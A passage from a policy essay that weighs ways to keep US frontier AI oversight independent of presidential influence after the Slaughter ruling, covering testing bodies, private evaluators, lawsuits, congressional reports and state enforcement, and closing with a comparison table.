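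Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that any override should be "scalpel-like" and that the company would revise the wording. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the AI blogger thezvi answered that Anthropic had long said Congress should override state laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that this draft did not provide one. He has the better argument. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would also have overridden state frontier laws, but it offered stronger federal powers in exchange.

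Anthropic would also benefit from a court-approval rule, since it lost access to its own models in June. That interest is a reason to read the draft carefully, but the rule would protect Anthropic's competitors equally.

### Bodies that test and advise

Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. He cited an older distinction between deciding whom to sue and doing work of "an investigative and informative nature" that helps Congress legislate. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) reads the passage as suggesting that courts may treat agencies with limited functions differently.

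Congress could use that opening to create a testing institute whose scientists would serve fixed terms and be removable only for cause. They would test frontier models and publish their findings, but could not write rules, issue licenses or sue. The institute would resemble the FTC's predecessor, the Bureau of Corporations. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop the safety standards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. NIST has technical expertise but is part of the Commerce Department.

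Obtaining the models would be the hard part. If a developer refused to hand one over, somebody would have to seek a court order, a decision *Slaughter* treats as executive, and the Justice Department could quietly decline to help. Congress could avoid some of these problems by placing the institute in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot fire, and by using congressional subpoenas.

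A president could still veto the institute's funding or tell agencies to ignore its findings, but he could not make a published test result secret again, even if it showed that an ally's safeguards had failed.

### Why the Federal Reserve exception doesn't fit

Supporters of an independent AI commission could argue that it deserves the same treatment as the Federal Reserve. Presidents are tempted to lower interest rates before an election and deal with the consequences later, and they may be just as tempted to allow the early release of a risky model because it lifts the stock market.

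This is a persuasive argument about good government but a weak legal one. The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the exception as narrow and based on the history of monetary policy, and AI regulation has no founding-era predecessor.

Giving the Federal Reserve itself authority over AI would be worse. Jones Day notes that the Court has not settled how much executive power the Fed may exercise while its governors are protected from at-will removal. Investigating AI companies would give the Fed's opponents a new argument against the exception that protects its governors, which survived by one vote.

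### Outside evaluators

The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on private evaluators, which it calls independent verification organizations. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire one. The evaluator could see unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

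Since private evaluators are not federal officers, *Slaughter* doesn't make them removable by the president. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, argues that competing evaluators can keep up with the technology better than a fixed set of government rules. It also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

The license is the weak point because Commerce would grant it and could revoke it, so an evaluator that criticized a president's ally might worry about its business. The bill lists the findings that require revocation, which would give a wronged evaluator something to argue in court. But some of those findings leave room for judgment, such as whether technical progress has made an evaluator's methods obsolete.

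Evaluators also face pressure from developers, who choose and pay them. The bill calls for conflict-of-interest rules and an annual Government Accountability Office report on whether evaluators are independent of the industry. Having a public agency assign evaluators to developers would reduce this pressure, but it would give politicians another decision to influence.

The White House has moved faster than Congress on AI oversight. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. No statute sets that deadline, so the president can drop it at any time.

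### Private lawsuits

The FTC Act doesn't let private citizens sue. Congress could pass a law that lets them, so that Depot's customers in the Larkfield example could recover their costs whatever the president thought of the developer. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

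People who sue AI developers over their own losses are not using the president's power, so *Slaughter* poses no problem for their lawsuits. The president can't order them to drop a case, but he could have the Justice Department support the developer in court or ask Congress to give developers immunity.

Lawsuits require an injured party who is willing to sue, though, and a near miss injures no one. Hugging Face's chief executive had no plans to sue even after a break-in. Lawsuits could also discourage developers from reporting accidents honestly, because plaintiffs would use a prompt, detailed account as evidence against them. Congress could reduce that risk by making required incident reports inadmissible while still letting victims obtain the underlying logs.

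### Reports to Congress

Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive every emergency order and a report twice a year on how the secretary had used that power. A list of serious incidents that led to no order would reveal more about favoritism.

Requiring reports to Congress is among the safest options legally. It will matter more from January, when Democrats take over both chambers, because committee chairs have less reason to read the reports closely if their own party holds the presidency. An administration can also weaken the requirement by sending reports late, classifying the important parts or claiming that they would reveal confidential advice.

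Publishing as much as possible would help, partly because members of Congress also favor particular companies. The merger studies found that companies did better when their local representatives sat on the relevant oversight committees. A report that only those committees could read might make it easier for their members to apply pressure on behalf of local companies.

### State attorneys general and state laws

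The president has much less control over the states. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They accuse it of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and failing to protect children. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they want penalties, damages, changes to the chatbot, and a ban on developing models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. The states have not yet proved their allegations.

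Trump could not have fired the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI. Most of them are Republicans, and they sued while he was praising the industry for policing itself. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said "we are not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

Some states also have laws written for frontier developers. Since the start of 2026, California has required the largest ones to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*.

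California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own published framework. A case against Larkfield would therefore be much simpler for the state than for the FTC, because the state would not have to show that any customer had relied on the promise to test in isolation. Larkfield couldn't avoid the law by publishing nothing, but it could write a vaguer framework. The $1 million maximum is also a small sum for a frontier developer.

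State enforcement is also subject to politics, because attorneys general are mostly elected and many hope for higher office. Democrats won the offices in Iowa and Kansas in November, so new officials will inherit two of the eight lawsuits and could change or drop them. States can also target critics, as Texas and Missouri did with Media Matters until federal courts stopped them. At least six states have used outside law firms to sue technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*. Outside firms may supply expertise, but hiring them also gives private lawyers influence over public cases.

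Uneven state rules are a problem. If one state judge barred OpenAI from building self-improving models, the order would affect customers in every other state. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, not the states, must control a technology so important to national security and foreign relations. Their argument is convincing for decisions to halt a frontier model, but less so for false advertising lawsuits, which states have handled for decades without a single national rule.

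The president's best chance of stopping states from regulating AI is for Congress to preempt their laws, because the FTC's draft statement on those laws has little legal force. The September Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three leading bills would now displace stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws, though Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the change by the end of November.

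The July version would let state attorneys general receive developers' audit and incident reports and sue for federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This provision is worth keeping because developers would face one national standard, but the president could not stop every case by controlling one department. Congress already lets states enforce some federal laws, such as the children's privacy law, so the provision would probably survive *Slaughter* as long as states sued on behalf of their own residents.

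### Getting past a veto

The federal options need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* notes that an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republicans in the House. Wiblin suggests attaching AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. Provisions for reporting requirements and contact logs are short enough to attach, but one creating a new regulator probably isn't.

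States can enforce their existing laws without the president's permission. The table compares each option with the FTC as it works now.

| Option | Treats like cases alike | Acts against allies | Leaves opponents alone | Makes bad news safe to report | Adds powers and skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties and deadlines | Yes, if the agency must publish reasons | Partly; it can still decline to sue | Little effect | Only if the law limits how the agency uses reports | Little, without new money |
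| Contact logs | Partly | Only if someone asks for the favor on the record | Deters direct requests | Little effect | No |
| Court approval | Little effect | No | Yes, unless the president uses another law | Slightly | No; it slows emergency action |
| Testing body | Yes, with the same tests for everyone | It can publish, but not punish | Mostly, since it cannot punish anyone | Yes, if it keeps reports from enforcers | Skills, but no enforcement |
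| Outside evaluators | Only with common standards | Partly; Commerce controls the license | Partly, for the same reason | Mixed, because evaluators must report grave risks | Skills |
| Private lawsuits | No; it depends on who sues | Yes | No; hostile groups can sue too | No, unless reports stay out of evidence | Damages, but only after harm |
| Reports to Congress | Partly | Mainly when the other party controls Congress | Mainly when the other party controls Congress | Leaks could make it worse | No |
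| State enforcement | No; states differ | Yes, in at least some states | Depends on the attorney general | Worse, with more possible enforcers | Broad laws, but states may need outside experts |
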